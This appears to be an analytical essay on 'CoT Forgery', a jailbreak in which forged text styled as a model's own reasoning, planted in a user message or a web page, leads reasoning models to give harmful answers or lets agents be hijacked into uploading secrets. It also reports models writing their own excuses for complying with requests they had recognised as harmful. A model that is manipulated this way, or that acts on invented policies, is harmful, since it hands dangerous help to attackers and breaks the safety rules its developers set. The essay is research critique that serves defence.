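The test on a conversation without tags shows that style alone can produce the internal pattern that the probe learned from tags. It is weaker evidence of a flaw than it first appears. The paper takes the view that the models should have been unable to tell the roles apart without tags. But recognising the speakers in an unlabelled conversation is useful, and style is the best evidence available when there are no tags. A person can usually work out who is speaking in a play in the same way after the names have been deleted.

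The evidence against the models comes from conversations in which the tag and the writing style indicate different roles. The tag is correct in these conversations, but the scores match the role suggested by the style. This happened with reasoning in user tags and with user text in tool tags, so the effect isn't limited to one pair of roles.

Even in these conversations, one could argue that the models made no mistake. Suppose an agent fetches a page of questions from a gardening forum. It will summarise the page better if it represents the text as questions from people. High Userness would then reflect the kind of text on the page, while another part of the model's activations represented where the text came from. Similarly, a user might paste in a chain of thought and ask for comments on it. The model would be right to represent the passage as reasoning, provided that it also represented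 it as something the user had sent.

The probes can't exclude this possibility because they were trained on neutral text, not to detect traces of a tag that remain when the style conflicts with it. A direct test would be to train a second kind of probe on deliberate mismatches between style and tag, using examples such as the same chain of thought in reasoning tags and in user tags. If that probe could reliably tell the two apart, the model would still contain information about the text's source, and the failure would lie in how the model uses it. The small but consistent effect of the tool tags suggests that the model retains at least some of this information.

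In their write-up, Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model has no separate features for text that is tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning, only a single feature that either can activate. In a note, they say more exactly that tags and style project to the same linear direction. This is a weaker claim, because two different representations can have the same projection onto one direction. The probe shows that tags and style are similar along the directions it measures, but not how much they differ along the others.

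Mogford found that styled and destyled forgeries produce very different activations in the model. A probe that assigns probabilities to five roles depends on only four independent directions in those activations, because the probabilities must sum to 1. About 95% of the difference between the styled and destyled activations lay outside those four directions. Within a single style, CoTness also no longer predicted which attacks would succeed.

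Most of the difference would lie outside the role directions even if role confusion fully explained the attack, because rewriting a passage changes its vocabulary, rhythm and sentence length, and a model has to represent all of this somewhere. The 95% is therefore weaker evidence against role confusion than it seems. But destyling changes much more than the probe's reading, and any of those other changes might affect what the model does.

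Ye replied that Mogford's analysis generally matched the team's findings. Ye described the directions the probes recover as downstream measurements of the model's internal role feature, and said the team never meant to equate them with the feature itself. A probe could then be a good indicator of role confusion without showing where in the model the confusion arises. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also means that the measured geometry alone isn't enough to determine whether the model has misidentified a source.

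An experiment with system messages gives the probes some independent support. Wang and colleagues had already found that a model they trained treated the text nearest the beginning as privileged, and Ye and colleagues looked for an internal counterpart in gpt-oss-20b. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens from the start. The untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, while the real system message scored about 5%. Every role's text occupied the same positions in the probes' training data, so the link between early position and the system role must come from the model.

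The scores also partly predicted the model's behavior. In 160 prompts, the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, and the researchers used the ratio of Systemness to Userness, measured before the model wrote anything, to predict which instruction it would follow. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ratio scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the length of the text and 0.60 for the overall size of the activations. If the scores reflected only writing style, there would be little reason for the ratio to beat those baselines, so the probes probably measure something connected with authority. But 0.74 is a moderate score and leaves many of the model's choices unexplained.

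## Why a model acts on its reasoning without checking it again

Ye and colleagues attribute CoT Forgery to a flaw in role perception combined with a model's trust in its own reasoning. The flaw is that writing style can outweigh the role tag, so a model can mistake a stranger's text for its own reasoning. This mistake would do little damage if the model gave its own reasoning no special weight, but developers want it to trust that reasoning because a chain of thought is meant to be acted on. Better role perception would remove the flaw and leave the trust in place. The evidence suggests that this trust has more limits than Ye and colleagues imply.

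### The argument from usefulness

Ye and colleagues give their argument in a few sentences of the write-up. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Reasoning helps a model only if later steps can build on earlier conclusions. If the model had to derive each conclusion again before using it, writing it down would have gained nothing.
2. Training rewards reasoning that helps, so a model learns to act on the conclusions it finds in its reasoning.
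3. A model will therefore act on any text it takes for its own reasoning, whoever wrote it.

They call the result "a kind of blanket trust". They leave the step about training mostly implicit, but without it the argument doesn't explain how the model came to have this trust.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) provides good evidence that reasoning is useful in this cumulative way. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b solved 37% of the problems at low reasoning effort and 92% at high effort, without tools. It writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. A model that derived every line a second time would need at least twice as many, and the second derivation could contain mistakes too.

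The step about training is also plausible. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the gpt-oss models to reason. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A model that works out a correct intermediate result and then ignores it will more often get the wrong answer and miss the reward.

But the same process rewards a model for catching its mistakes, because a chain of thought that finds and fixes an error also ends in a correct answer. Ye and colleagues write that reasoning has a separate role because a visible answer should be clean and concise, while reasoning has to be free to try dead ends and backtrack, and training can't easily reward both in a single stretch of text. A model couldn't backtrack if it always trusted its earlier conclusions. So the premises support only the weaker claim that a model tends to act on those conclusions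 unless something looks wrong.

### Conclusions about policy

A request for dangerous information calls for a different kind of conclusion from a maths problem. OpenAI taught its models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering, a method introduced in its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Earlier methods used written safety policies only to label answers as good or bad, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

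OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It puts the relevant policy in the system message, gives the model a request, and collects the model's reasoning and answer. A second model with access to the policies filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the system message and trains the reasoning model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policies itself. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the second model scores new responses against the policies.

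In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 an encoded request for a payment method that the police can't trace, and tells it not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, considers the policy, concludes that it isn't allowed to help someone break the law, and refuses. With this method, o1 outperformed GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests that Ye and colleagues later used.

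For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI used the method to teach refusal, resistance to jailbreaks and the instruction hierarchy.

Deleting the policy from the training examples may have made models more likely to apply a stated policy without checking it. When a model trained this way handles a request, the string normally contains the model's own statement of the policy but not the official text, so the model has nothing to compare its statement with. Training also did little to teach the model to check such statements, because the policy stated in the filtered examples would nearly always have been right. A forgery supplies such a statement, an invented rule that permits the request, and leaves the model only to apply it, as it practised doing in training.

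Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation. A proper test would compare the same model before and after this training. The forgeries also worked at least as well on models from three Chinese developers, so if deference to policy explains the attack in general, it can't be limited to OpenAI's models. Those developers may have used similar training.

However, a model trained by deliberative alignment has the real rules in its weights, and it applied them almost perfectly when the same requests came without a forgery. It could have recalled the real rule and detected that the invented one contradicts it.

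### The model reasons again after the forgery

The model also had a chance to check the forged reasoning, because it writes a new chain of thought after reading it. In the chat example from Ye and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b repeats the forged logic in its new reasoning and then gives the harmful answer. The hijacked agent did recall the real rule before doing the same.

In a chat, the position of the passage is another clue. OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning of earlier turns from the string, so the string should normally contain no finished reasoning when a new request arrives.

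Ye and colleagues describe the models as treating the forgery as a conclusion they have already reached and acting on it. The transcripts fit a slightly different account, in which the model has to mistake the forgery for its own reasoning only once, when it restates the forged conclusion in its new chain of thought. After that, the conclusion really is part of the model's own reasoning, in its own words and inside the correct tags, so the visible answer can follow from it without further confusion about who wrote what.

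gpt-oss-120b can usually find mistakes in reasoning when asked to, so inability is probably not why the restatement goes unchallenged. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the model chains of thought and asked it to locate the first wrong step. It found the step in about 91% of cases for multi-step arithmetic and 78% for logical deduction, compared with 44% and 41% for GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model. Yet gpt-oss-120b complied with most harmful requests when forged reasoning came with them. It may have caught the errors in the test because it had been told to look for them.

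### What happens when someone alters a model's reasoning

Researchers can study this trust more directly by editing a real chain of thought and letting the model continue. This became much easier in January 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model whose weights and full reasoning were public. Early results suggested that reasoning models were easily misled. In one demonstration, changing a single digit in the product at the end of a correct multiplication led a model to write illogical steps and arrive at the wrong number. Von Recum and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which models struggled to recover from a misleading start to their reasoning. They object that the misleading text was unrelated to anything the model had written, which made the set-up resemble an attack on the prompt. That resemblance makes the result more relevant to CoT Forgery.

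In their own experiment, the researchers tested nine open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition maths problems that all nine could solve, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each model's correct chains of thought at one of five points, altered them, and had the same model continue from there eight times. Some alterations were harmless, such as a paraphrase, while others added gibberish, a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact.

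The models mostly recovered. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Larger models did better, and alterations near the start did more damage. This is evidence against blanket trust, because a model that accepted everything in its reasoning would have relied on the invented fact.

Models tended to recover through short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". In some conditions, recovery made the reasoning more than three times its normal length. Paraphrasing preserved the content of the reasoning but removed the expressions of doubt, and afterwards the models reasoned more briefly and made more mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other alterations changed only the latest step. Still, it suggests that checking depends partly on style, in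 that a model continuing text that expresses doubt will tend to express more of it. Forged reasoning goes more or less straight to its conclusion, which might make a model less likely to check it, even if the model could correctly identify who had written it.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model can also reject its reasoning without any visible sign of doubt. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On one set of school maths problems, the R1 models openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55 to 78% of cases, the error led to a wrong conclusion at the end of the chain of thought, but the visible answer was still right. In one example, the reasoning ends with $20 and the model answers $18. Qwen3-4B openly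 corrected itself more often, in 43% of cases on the same problems and 82% on a harder set.

The models might have remembered the answers from training, or skipped the reasoning and solved the problem afresh. Phan and colleagues tested the first possibility with new, unpublished problems. They tested the second by hiding the question, so the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. The effect persisted in both tests.

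Unlike the inserted errors, errors that the models made themselves were rarely corrected in the answer. Without any tampering, a correct answer followed a wrong chain of thought in at most 1.9% of problems. On the school problems, roughly nine in ten of the wrong conclusions were repeated in the answer. This is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because a model makes its own errors on problems it finds hard, and if thousands of tokens of reasoning didn't lead to the solution, a short reply is unlikely to. The inserted errors were on problems that the model could mostly solve.

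How much a model trusts a conclusion thus seems to depend on whether it has another way to reach the right one. It can recompute 3 + 4, but a statement about what a company's policy permits is much harder to verify, because nothing in the request settles it and the model can only compare a written rule with a remembered one. Experiments on maths problems may therefore understate how far a model trusts its reasoning about policy. I expect the same experiment with false policy statements would show less recovery, but these studies didn't include one.

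### Whether models notice words put in their mouths

A model could also protect itself by noticing that it didn't write a passage, whatever the passage says. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* with gpt-oss-120b and three other large open models. They altered half of the chains of thought, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked them whether it had, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

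The models were only slightly better than chance at detecting changes to their reasoning, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were consistent with chance. Swapping in another model's reasoning for the same problem was about as hard to detect. Models that received no warning performed at chance. An irrelevant inserted step was easier to detect, and models that were told there was one could identify it 43 to 90% of the time.

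The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. This is consistent with the same forgeries working on models from several developers. If a model can't easily tell its own style of reasoning from another model's, a forgery only has to sound roughly like a model's reasoning to work.

These tests depend on what a model can report, which may be a poor guide to what influences it. Ye and colleagues mention that many models, when asked in the visible conversation, deny having reasoned at all, even though the reasoning is in the string and shapes the reply. The researchers suspect that training never rewarded the models for describing it. Some recent models, though, can quote their reasoning.

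In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model reports that text attributed to it is not its own, and whether it goes along with the text. They asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then began the model's response for it with an argument for the other choice.

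When the inserted text took the form of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 49% of cases. When asked afterwards, it identified about 35% of the insertions as foreign and never identified its own text as foreign. In a quarter of cases it returned to its preference without identifying the insertion, and in 11% it identified the insertion but had gone along with it. It did neither in about 40% of cases and both in the rest. Across all eight models in the study, the rate of identifying insertions had almost no correlation with the rate of returning to the model's own preference.

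These figures depend partly on how the test was run. Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't let outsiders write in its real reasoning channel, so the researchers put a block marked as thinking in the visible response, which may have looked odd to the model. The detection rate also depended heavily on the question, rising to 95% with the most effective prompting, so the model had more information about the source than it usually reported. An earlier post by some of the same researchers, *Prefill awareness* by Africa, Souly and colleagues, likewise found that models rarely raise the matter unprompted.

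An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to say the text wasn't their own, while a conclusion contrary to their preferences mainly made them more likely to abandon it. If this also holds for CoT Forgery, good imitation keeps a model from noticing the forgery, but the model could still reject the conclusion because it conflicts with its training to refuse. OpenAI's 2025 models usually didn't reject it, even when the stated reason was absurd.

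### When the model invents the excuse itself

Whereas all these experiments used text written by someone else, *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models acting on reasoning they had written themselves. Yong and Bach sent the StrongREJECT requests, without a jailbreak, to open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had received extra reasoning training in subjects such as maths and code.

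The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before the reasoning training and 60 to 95% of the time after it. (The judge counted fairly mild answers as harmful, so these rates aren't comparable with those for CoT Forgery.) The chain of thought contained a sentence explaining away the harm in 20 to 60% of the harmful cases. For example, when asked how to steal card details from a shop's customers, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this.

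Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. GPT-5 identified the self-jailbreaking sentences, and its judgments mostly agreed with the researchers' labels on 250 examples. In more than 85% of cases, the model had already recognised in the same chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal. The hijacked agent had also recognised the problem first.

To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach took 102 examples from a model called s1.1-7B. They stopped the model after an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. They then compared the model's activations for the two versions along two directions, one associated with complying and one with perceiving a request as harmful. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, whereas the replacement sentences barely changed either. When they artificially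 raised the harmfulness score again after an excuse, the model refused more often.

The reasoning here is the model's own, so there is no role confusion, but an unsupported assumption still helped the model treat a request it had recognised as criminal as acceptable. On this evidence, trust in reasoning can cause harm without an attacker, and role confusion lets an attacker supply the assumption. Yong and Bach also report that sentences of this kind from one model can jailbreak other models, which is close to CoT Forgery.

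But the excuses are only part of the explanation, since many of the harmful cases had none. s1.1-7B also had a much higher compliance score than the original model at the end of the request, before it had started reasoning, so its excuses might partly result from an existing inclination to comply.

A small change in training was enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests even after it had written excuses for complying. s1.1-7B had learned to reason from about 1,000 examples. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety and trained it again, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its ability in maths and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained excuses for complying, written in the model's own reasoning and style.

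## The green-shirt justification and what it shows

Ye and colleagues tested whether models examine the reasons in forged reasoning at all. They used absurd reasons, such as that the colour of a person's shirt decides whether they may have a drug recipe. A false statement about company policy can be hard for a model to check, but doubting a claim like this doesn't require looking up a rule. Forgeries with absurd reasons succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 63% for forgeries with plausible ones.

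### The experiment

The researchers repeated the chat experiment with the StrongREJECT requests, changing only the instructions to the language model that wrote the forgeries. It now had to justify compliance by a condition unrelated to the request, such as the user wearing a green shirt, having a lucky coin or a dog, or the time being after ten at night. They call the test a logic ablation because an ablation removes or spoils one part of something to see how much that part contributed.

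If all six models received all 313 requests in both versions, each average covers 1,878 attempts, and chance could move the difference between the averages by about three points either way. Absurd reasons therefore lowered the attack's success rate by somewhere between zero and six points. Ordinary forgeries, which gave plausible reasons, averaged 60%, 61% and 63% in the paper's three chat experiments, so the difference between absurd and plausible reasons is no larger than the variation among those experiments. Destyling, which kept the reasons and changed the wording, lowered the success rate by 51 points.

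Ye and colleagues chart the results for each model and describe success as high across all of them, but they don't give separate percentages in the text. The three-point difference is an average over six models, so one model could have dropped by 18 points while the others stayed the same. The most resistant GPT-5 model complied with only 17% of the requests in the main experiment, so a drop that large would have reduced the attack's success on it to zero. The paper's description of success as high on every model makes this unlikely, but it is a loose description for models that differed so much in the main experiment.

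The 60% also covers all the absurd conditions, so it isn't the success rate of the green shirt alone. The shirt became famous through an illustration in which three models explain how to make cocaine. The researchers ran this test only in chat. The forgeries that hijacked agents gave a more sensible-sounding reason, so it remains open whether an absurd one would also get an agent to upload a file of passwords.

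### Two invented rules

The ordinary forgeries were plausible only in a limited sense. Each relied on an invented policy that permitted the specific act requested. The absurd forgeries also stated an invented policy, but with a sillier condition attached. The experiment therefore compared two false rules, one of which sounded more like something a company might write, rather than a good argument and a bad one. That comparison would be difficult with these requests because there are few good arguments for granting them.

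The logic of the absurd forgeries is valid. If a rule permits the request when the user is wearing a green shirt, and the user is wearing one, then the rule permits the request. A model checking the inference would find no mistaken step, so it would have to object to the rule itself.

Willison (2026), a software developer who was already writing about prompt injection in 2022, reproduces the opening of the message in the best-known example. The user explicitly mentions the green shirt before the forged reasoning begins, so the model doesn't have to rely on the forgery for that detail. The model can't see the user, but it has no particular reason to doubt a remark about clothing.

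The researchers chose the green shirt because it is irrelevant, and they used coins and dogs in the same way. The shirt may have encouraged a misreading, however. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine* includes the words "as long as they believe a user is wearing a green shirt", which makes the model's belief about the shirt sound like the cause. The link between clothing and drug policy exists only in the forged passage. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models believed in this link beforehand or would still believe in it in the next conversation.

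The experiment also didn't test whether the models could recognise the excuse as a bad one if asked, so the fact that they acted on it doesn't show that they couldn't. They probably could, since gpt-oss-120b can usually find mistakes in reasoning when told to look for them, and it would be unlikely to call the shirt rule a good reason to give out a drug recipe.

### From an unexamined reason to a settled decision

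Ye and colleagues argue that if a model had taken the forged passage for the user's words, it would have judged the passage as a claim and rejected absurd claims more often than plausible ones. The models rejected both about equally often, so Ye and colleagues conclude that the models treated the passage as a decision they had already made, rather than as a claim to judge.

The write-up contrasts this with most other jailbreaks, which it describes as persuasion. Suppose a user claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. The claim might persuade a model to answer a question about safe limits, but probably not to help plan a poisoning. If a jailbreak works by persuasion, it should succeed more often when the reason is better and less often when the request is more dangerous.

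The absurd forgeries test the first of these predictions, and the quality of the reason made little difference. On the second, the researchers think extreme requests succeed as often as others because a model that thinks it has already decided has "nothing to push back against". But they publish no success rates by severity, and the GPT-5 models did not comply with 48 to 83% of the requests, which could include most of the worst ones. If so, severity still affected whether those models complied.

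The researchers could check this by sorting their existing results by severity. The absurd forgeries would be especially informative, because a model that weighs reasons against harm should be least likely to accept the silliest excuses for the most dangerous requests.

The argument's last step is its weakest, because a model can fail to evaluate a reason without mistaking the passage for its own reasoning.

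### Other explanations

The models might defer to anything that reads like a policy, whoever wrote it. OpenAI had trained several of them to reason about written safety policies before answering, so this habit would not be surprising. The absurd forgeries don't rule out this explanation, because they state a policy just as the ordinary ones do.

Destyling rules out the simplest version of this explanation. The destyled forgeries still contained the invented policy, but most failed, so stating the policy in plain words was usually not enough. They also still included an extra paragraph of justification, so the models probably didn't comply merely because the request came with one.

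A subtler version is still possible. The reasoning of OpenAI's 2025 models was full of references to policy, so rule-related language was part of their style. When the second model removed the typical features of that style, it may also have made the rule sound less official. The target models might then have been responding to official-sounding language, without mistaking the passage for their own reasoning.

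Two further tests would help distinguish role confusion from deference to policy. One is to state the rule in the formal language of a published policy document, which sounds official but not like private reasoning. If the success rate stayed near 60%, deference to policy would be the better explanation. The other is to forge reasoning that approves the request without citing any rule. If role confusion is the cause, that should still work fairly well.

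Another possibility is that the excuse has no effect, and the models respond only to the style and the conclusion. Willison comes close to this view, writing that models seem to "take the style of the text more seriously than the actual text". This is mostly compatible with role confusion, since a model that treats the decision as already made has little reason to recheck the grounds for it. But if the models ignored the excuse, they never accepted an absurd reason, so its absurdity isn't evidence of how gullible they are.

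In the example from Ye and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b repeated the forged logic, but a model could repeat a reason without depending on it. A more direct test would use a forgery whose condition is plainly false. If the rule requires a green shirt and the user has just mentioned wearing a red one, a model that applies the rule unquestioningly should refuse, while one that takes only the conclusion from the forgery should comply anyway. A forgery that gives no reason would be a useful second comparison.

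Absurd reasons might also make up for being unconvincing by being unfamiliar. Safety training probably includes many excuses that people actually try, such as claiming to be a doctor or a researcher, but few claims of special permission because of a lucky coin. A model that has memorised attacks will refuse what looks familiar, which could bring the success rate of plausible excuses close to that of absurd ones even if models do respond to how convincing a reason is. This explanation is less likely than indifference to the reason, because it requires two unrelated effects of almost the same size, but the published results don't rule it out.

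### The missing combination

Taken together, the absurd forgeries and the destyled ones cover three of the four possible combinations of reason and style. The table gives the average success rates in the chat experiments:

| | In the style of the model's reasoning | In ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible reason | 60–63% | 10% |
| Absurd reason | 60% | No published result |

The requests alone succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. Mogford replicated the attack on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and also tested only the two combinations in the top row. The forgeries succeeded on 12 requests and their destyled versions on 4.

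The argument from absurdity depends on the empty cell. Ye and colleagues assume that a model would examine and reject an absurd claim if it recognised the claim as coming from outside. This is easy to believe, and the missing figure is probably no higher than 10%, since an absurd excuse in plain words should hardly do better than a plausible one. But a low figure alone would not support the argument, which also requires that the quality of a reason affects the models when the reason is in ordinary prose but not when it is in the style of their own reasoning.

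If absurd reasons in ordinary prose also succeeded 10% of the time, the quality of an outsider's reasons would matter as little to the models as the quality of the reasons in a forgery. Accepting an absurd reason would then no longer be a sign that a model had mistaken a passage for its own reasoning, and the green-shirt justification would add almost nothing to the destyling result.

If the figure were instead 3%, the result would support Ye and colleagues. A fall from 10% to 3% would be far too large to attribute to chance with nearly 1,900 attempts of each kind. It would be a little more than twice the fall from 63% to 60% in percentage points, but this understates the difference, because a rate that starts at 10% can't fall very far. The odds of success, which are a fairer comparison, would fall by a factor of more than three in ordinary prose, compared with about 1.1 in the style of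 the model's reasoning.

Milder requests would make a better test. For some borderline questions, a plausible reason in ordinary prose might persuade a model about half the time. If an absurd reason then hardly ever worked in ordinary prose but still worked in the style of the model's reasoning, that would be strong evidence that the style had stopped the model from weighing the reason. This design would also control for any advantage absurd excuses gain from being unfamiliar, because they would be equally unfamiliar in both styles.

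The role probes could provide a different kind of check. Ye and colleagues analysed the probe scores of 626 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the 313 ordinary forgeries and their destyled versions. If role confusion explains why absurd reasons work, absurd forgeries should have about the same CoTness as ordinary ones. If they scored much lower but succeeded just as often, that would suggest another cause.

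### Odd text that models do notice

Cui has said that models do sometimes flag inserted text, in her experience when it is too unusual or logically inconsistent. The green-shirt result is hard to reconcile with this. A rule that makes a drug recipe depend on clothing is surely unusual, yet forgeries with such rules worked almost as well as the others.

Part of the answer may be that the absurd forgeries were unusual only in content and still had the right style. Cui takes the models' reaction to odd text as further evidence that they rely on style. Ye suggests something similar in online comments posted as charlescye. Ye thinks that when a model resists injections better after being told to look for them, it may only be spotting text that doesn't match its usual output. A forgery about a lucky coin could pass that check if it had the right vocabulary and sentence structure.

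This doesn't account for logical inconsistency, which is a matter of content. The absurd forgeries were consistent, because their conclusion followed from the invented rule, but a passage that contradicted itself might have done much worse. The conditions were also all similar, mostly small everyday facts about the user, so the experiment gives little evidence of how strange a reason would have to be before a model rejected it.

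Cui was also describing a different set-up, prefills, in which someone writes the start of the model's own turn and the model continues from it. In CoT Forgery the passage sits in the user's message or in a web page. A model may be more likely to comment on strange words in its own turn than in someone else's. Cui's remark is an informal observation, and it may be based on models other than the six in the experiment.

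Finally, a model can notice that something is odd and comply anyway. Cui adds that inserted text can still affect a model's behavior after the model has noticed it, and the study of prefills by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found cases of this in Claude Opus 4.5. The 60% success rate could therefore mean that the models never considered whether the shirt was a good reason, as Ye and colleagues believe, or that they saw it was a bad one and complied anyway. The gpt-oss models' chains of thought are fully visible, so counting how often they question the excuse before complying would help distinguish the two explanations.

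## Does mistaking the source cause the model to comply?

If a model complies because it has mistaken a forgery for its own reasoning, the forgery should look like reasoning in the model's activations, and attacks should succeed more often when the resemblance is stronger. Ye and colleagues tested both predictions with their role probes, which use a token's activations to estimate which role's tags surround it.

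### Probe scores on real attacks

Ye and colleagues ran the probes on all 313 chat attacks against gpt-oss-20b. The forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness and only 3% Userness, even though it was inside the user's message. The reasoning that the model then wrote for itself averaged 68% CoTness, lower than the forgeries. Ye and colleagues suggest that a forgery contains the typical features of reasoning in a more concentrated form.

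Destyled forgeries, which keep the argument but not the style, averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness, so on balance the model correctly represented them as the user's text.

The paper also gives a lower figure for destyled text, 20%, in the table that breaks style down into separate features. That table sets a CoTness score beside each success rate:

| Change to the forgery | CoTness | Success rate |
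|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One common phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five common phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Syntax | 42% | 26% |
| Full destyling | 20% | 10% |

Ye and colleagues don't explain why the table has 20% where the rest of the paper has 29%. The table's full destyling may combine the separate edits, while the 29% comes from a free rewrite of each passage. The 29% is the safer figure because it appears in both the main text and the appendix and has a matching Userness score. The table's success rates seem to be averages over all six models. If so, its CoTness scores must come from a smaller group, probably gpt-oss-20b alone, since only the two gpt-oss models can be probed.

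Even so, the rows follow the order that role confusion predicts. Edits that lowered CoTness more never left the attack more successful than edits that lowered it less.

Within a forgery, CoTness starts low and quickly climbs until it matches or exceeds that of genuine reasoning. Destyled text never reaches that level. Ye and colleagues call this climb "progressive conviction" and speculate, without testing the idea, that a similar build-up helps very long jailbreak prompts work. The climb may simply occur because a token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point, and the first few words of a passage contain little style. It is still evidence that the model did not rely on the tags, because the user tag comes before the whole passage and would have kept the score low throughout.

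In the agent attacks, the model mistook text in a web page for both a user order and its own reasoning. Across 100 attacks, the forged reasoning averaged 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness, while the fake user order before it averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. Ye and colleagues consider both mistakes essential, since the model would probably refuse the order alone. The forged reasoning clearly helped, but it wasn't always essential for gpt-oss-20b, which obeyed the order alone in about a quarter of runs.

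### CoTness and success over 626 attempts

To test whether attacks with higher CoTness succeeded more often, the researchers pooled the 313 forgeries with their 313 destyled versions. They measured the CoTness of each passage before the model wrote anything, then grouped the 626 attempts by score. The success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

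The sample mixes two kinds of text that differ in both CoTness and success. Such a mixture can produce a pattern that looks like a dose-response curve, with success rising as CoTness rises, even if CoTness has no effect.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose there are 1,000 styled forgeries, of which 90% succeed whatever their CoTness, and 1,000 destyled ones, of which 10% succeed whatever their CoTness. Styled texts tend to score higher, but the two ranges overlap. Sorting all 2,000 by CoTness into five equal groups might give this:

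| CoTness group | Destyled texts | Styled texts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 400 | 0 | 40 | 10% |
| Second | 350 | 50 | 80 | 20% |
| Middle | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Fourth | 50 | 350 | 320 | 80% |
| Highest | 0 | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The success rate climbs smoothly from 10% to 90% as CoTness increases, although CoTness doesn't affect whether any individual attack succeeds. It only indicates which kind of text an attack probably used.

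The real curve has almost the same end points, which are close to the success rates of destyled and ordinary forgeries. So the curve adds little to the destyling result unless CoTness also predicts success among texts of the same style.

Mogford found that CoTness apparently doesn't predict compliance among texts of the same style, or only poorly. Ye, commenting online as charlescye, agreed that prediction within a style is "ineffective", and argued that the method needs a lot of variation in CoTness, which texts of one style don't have. This is reasonable. Height similarly helps to predict who is good at basketball, but much less so among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

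Mogford's sample also had only 16 requests. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to stand out from chance, so a moderate link would probably have gone unnoticed. Ye and colleagues have 313 attacks of each style, enough to detect a correlation just above 0.1. A separate curve for each style, drawn from their existing data, would be much more informative than the combined one.

### One command in 212 framings

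The second test avoids much of this problem by never changing the attacker's words. Ye and colleagues returned to ordinary injections, wrote a single command to upload a file of secrets, and placed it in 212 framings. Some stated in plain words who had supposedly written the command. Others surrounded it with the message headers of other companies' models, or with slightly altered versions of them. Thirty were controls that suggested no role.

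For each of 1,000 trials, the researchers randomly chose a framing and one of ten Wikipedia articles, then had gpt-oss-20b summarise the article. They measured Userness on the command alone. Because its wording was always the same, any difference in the score had to come from how the surrounding text changed the model's representation of the command.

False claims about the source raised the Userness score. Framings that attributed the command to the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by Userness. The success rate also rose with the score, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

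This sample also mixes different kinds of framing, so Ye and colleagues checked whether Userness still mattered after they took the claimed role into account. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If $p$ is the probability that an attack succeeds and $U$ is the command's Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, the result was

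$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the framing attributes the command to the user and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ does the same for a tool. Both are 0 if the framing attributes the command to the assistant.

If a framing names the user and gives the command a Userness of 20%, the right-hand side is −2.16 + 1.20 + 0.84, or about −0.12. That means odds of 0.89 and a 47% chance of success. For another framing that names the user but gives a Userness of 30%, the total is 0.48, the odds are 1.62 and the chance of success is 62%. Ten more percentage points of Userness therefore multiply the odds by about 1.8. Allowing for sampling error, the true factor is probably between 1.4 and 2.4.

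This is better evidence than the CoTness curve. Userness also predicted success among the framings that named the user, so the difference between naming the user and naming a tool can't fully explain the result. The remaining differences are in details like punctuation and layout, which would be unlikely to matter much unless they changed how the model read the command.

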